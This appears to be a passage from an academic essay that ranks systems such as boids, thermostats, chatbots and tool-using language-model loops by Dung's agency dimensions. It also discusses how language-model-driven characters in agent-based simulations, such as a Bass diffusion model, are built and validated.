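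This mistake is more relevant to planning than a missing skill would be, because GPT-6 Astra failed to check whether its own set-up had caused the result. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that later models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also fell short of Epoch's standard for its employees. Someone who gives such failures a lot of weight could lower the tool loop's planning score to moderate. The tool loop would still score at least as high as every other system in the table on every dimension.

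### Why the boid and the chatbot have no order

Dung's rule ranks neither the boid nor the chatbot above the other, because each scores higher on some dimensions. The boid scores higher on autonomy and efficacy because it starts its own moves and changes its simulated world. The chatbot scores higher on the other three. It can represent trains, menus and arguments and plan several steps ahead, while the boid registers only positions and velocities.

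Most of the doubtful scores don't affect this result. If we score the chatbot's intentionality as none, it still scores higher on goal-directedness and planning. If we give it some autonomy for what it has learned, the boid still scores higher on efficacy.

The boid's score for goal-directedness matters much more. Dung makes every other score depend on having a goal, so lowering this one to none would reduce the boid's whole row to none, and the chatbot would have more agency. The comparison therefore depends on whether staying close to whichever neighbours are in range counts as seeking a state. The ordinary boid has no goal on List's stricter test, so a reader who finds that test more convincing should rank the chatbot higher.

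The chatbot also has no fixed rank relative to the thermostat or the grid walker. Both of them act without a prompt and affect something directly, but the chatbot plans better.

The thermostat does rank above the boid. They tie on four dimensions, but the thermostat scores higher on efficacy because it heats a real room. A thermostat running the same program in a simulated house would lose this lead. That makes sense if efficacy measures how much a system affects the physical world, but it seems an odd reason to call one system more of an agent than another.

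### Why the tool loop ranks above the chatbot

The same language model has more agency when it runs in a tool loop than when it answers a single message. The two systems score the same on goal-directedness and intentionality, but the loop scores higher on the other three dimensions because it has tools, repeated calls and stored notes.

This is probably the most reliable ranking in the table, because both systems use the same network. If we have overestimated the network's beliefs or its ability to reflect, we have done so in both rows, and correcting the mistake would not change their order. A similar correction could change the order of two different kinds of system.

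On these scores, the tool loop also has more agency than the thermostat, the boid and the grid walker. Its ranking above the thermostat would not hold if we took Dung's wording literally and gave the thermostat high efficacy. The thermostat would then score higher on that dimension, and we could not rank either system above the other, even though the loop can build a website and manage a calendar and the thermostat can only switch the heating on and off. This suggests that efficacy should depend on how many things a system can change, as well as whether it can change them without help.

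### Simulated characters that run on language models

Simulated figures can be more complex than boids. A language model can control them, as GPT-OSS-20B controlled a grid walker. Park and colleagues' simulated town made this idea widely known in 2023, and researchers have since used language models to simulate much larger populations.

A simulated character run by a language model has the model's knowledge and some of its ability to plan, as a chatbot does. As with a boid, the simulator calls on it repeatedly without waiting for a user. It can affect only its virtual world, so its efficacy is minimal. By the table's standards, it has more agency than a chatbot answering one message and less than a tool loop.

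Haase and Pokutta (2025), in *Beyond Static Responses*, arrange language-model systems in six levels, and illustrate them with an email inbox:

| Level | System | What it does with the inbox |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tool | Summarizes a message on request |
| 1 | Role | Replies in the style of an executive assistant |
| 2 | Agent-like model | Learns the user's preferences and drafts replies |
| 3 | Fully agentic model | Monitors the inbox and follows up without a prompt |
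| 4 | Multi-agent system | Several assistants divide the work between them |
| 5 | Complex adaptive system | A population simulates communication across an organization |

The first four levels broadly match the move from a chatbot to a tool loop. The last two add more agents and more interaction between them, which doesn't necessarily make any single member more of an agent. A flock of boids also produces patterns that nobody wrote into the rules, but each boid is as simple in the flock as it is alone.

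Large populations also limit how elaborate each member can be. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (Chopra, 2025) examines this trade-off and presents a simulation of 8.4 million New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic. The simulation uses a technique called LLM archetypes to balance complex behaviour against the computation it requires.

### What language models add to rule-based simulations

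Language models let simulated people talk, negotiate and respond to situations that no programmer anticipated. But Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell argue in *Too human to model* (2026) that these abilities can make a simulation harder to learn from. They use a thought experiment based on the Bass model, a standard account of how new products spread.

In the rule-based version, every simulated consumer has two chances to adopt the product each year. Advertising succeeds with probability p. Imitation succeeds with probability q multiplied by the share of the consumer's neighbours who have already adopted. Suppose p is 0.01, q is 0.15, and four of a consumer's ten neighbours own the product. Her chance of adopting it this year is

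1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.15 × 0.4) ≈ 0.07

If the product spreads more slowly in the simulation than it did in reality, the modeller can raise q and rerun it. Each number has a clear meaning, so the modeller can also say what the change represents.

Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing the consumers with 100 characters controlled by language models, among them Novy, who loves new technology, and Stony, who distrusts it. Problems arise at every step. One conversation has to represent a year of influence. Unrestricted characters may talk about the weather or never finish, so the modeller has to limit the topics and length of their conversations. She could have them adopt the product after seeing six advertisements, but then they would not need to talk.

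Stony should also stay cautious from one conversation to the next, yet still be able to change his mind over many years. But he might give in immediately because Novy falsely claims that the two of them once saw the product working. If the final curve looks wrong, there is no number like q to adjust, so the modeler has to rewrite prompts by trial and error.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that such characters fall into an "uncanny valley", more realistic than rule-based agents but recognizably not human. They recommend using the characters when the conversation itself is of interest, as in mock trials, negotiations and role-play training.

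The thought experiment also shows that a character's agency depends on the modeller as well as the language model. If the modeller requires a character to adopt the product after six advertisements, the character is no more autonomous in that respect than a boid, however fluently it explains its decision. A profile should therefore describe the character as it runs in the simulation, including its restrictions, rather than the most the language model can do.

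### How researchers check such simulations

Because a simulation can reproduce a phenomenon without reproducing its cause, Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, distinguish reproducing a phenomenon from doing so by something like the process that causes it in reality.

In an example borrowed from the philosopher Carl Craver, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, because sliding one along the other adds lengths and log(ab) = log a + log b. The sticks give the same answers as a person doing multiplication, but few people multiply this way. Similarly, simulated voters might split into hostile camps because people do so under certain conditions, or because the language model was trained on many descriptions of political division.

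According to Zhao and colleagues, early studies of simulations with language models often relied on believability, for instance by asking people whether they thought a human wrote the dialogue. The studies also tended to treat evidence about individual characters as evidence about the society as a whole. Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2025 review by Larooij and colleagues, which found that a number of studies lacked proper validation or ignored established work on simulation.

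These shortcomings matter most when researchers want to predict the effects of something new. A model that reproduces people's past behaviour may be reliable for similar cases, but it gives little support to predictions of how they would respond to an untried policy. To support such predictions, the modeller needs some reason to think that the causes in the simulation correspond to causes in the world.

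Believability is also weak evidence of agency, because people readily see intentions even in moving triangles. A plausible mechanism would not settle whether a simulated person is an agent either, because a good model of people need not contain agents. Simple rules reproduce flocking, for example, although each simulated bird, or boid, has hardly any agency. An agent can also be a poor model of people, as a simulated New Yorker would be if it pursued its goals with great flexibility but behaved unlike real New Yorkers.

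To find out whether a simulated character has a goal, researchers have to change its circumstances. If a character is organizing a party, they could close the venue and see whether it looks for another. They could then delete its memories of the party and run the same day again. If it still invited guests, its behaviour would come more from patterns the language model learned about how such stories go than from any plan of its own.
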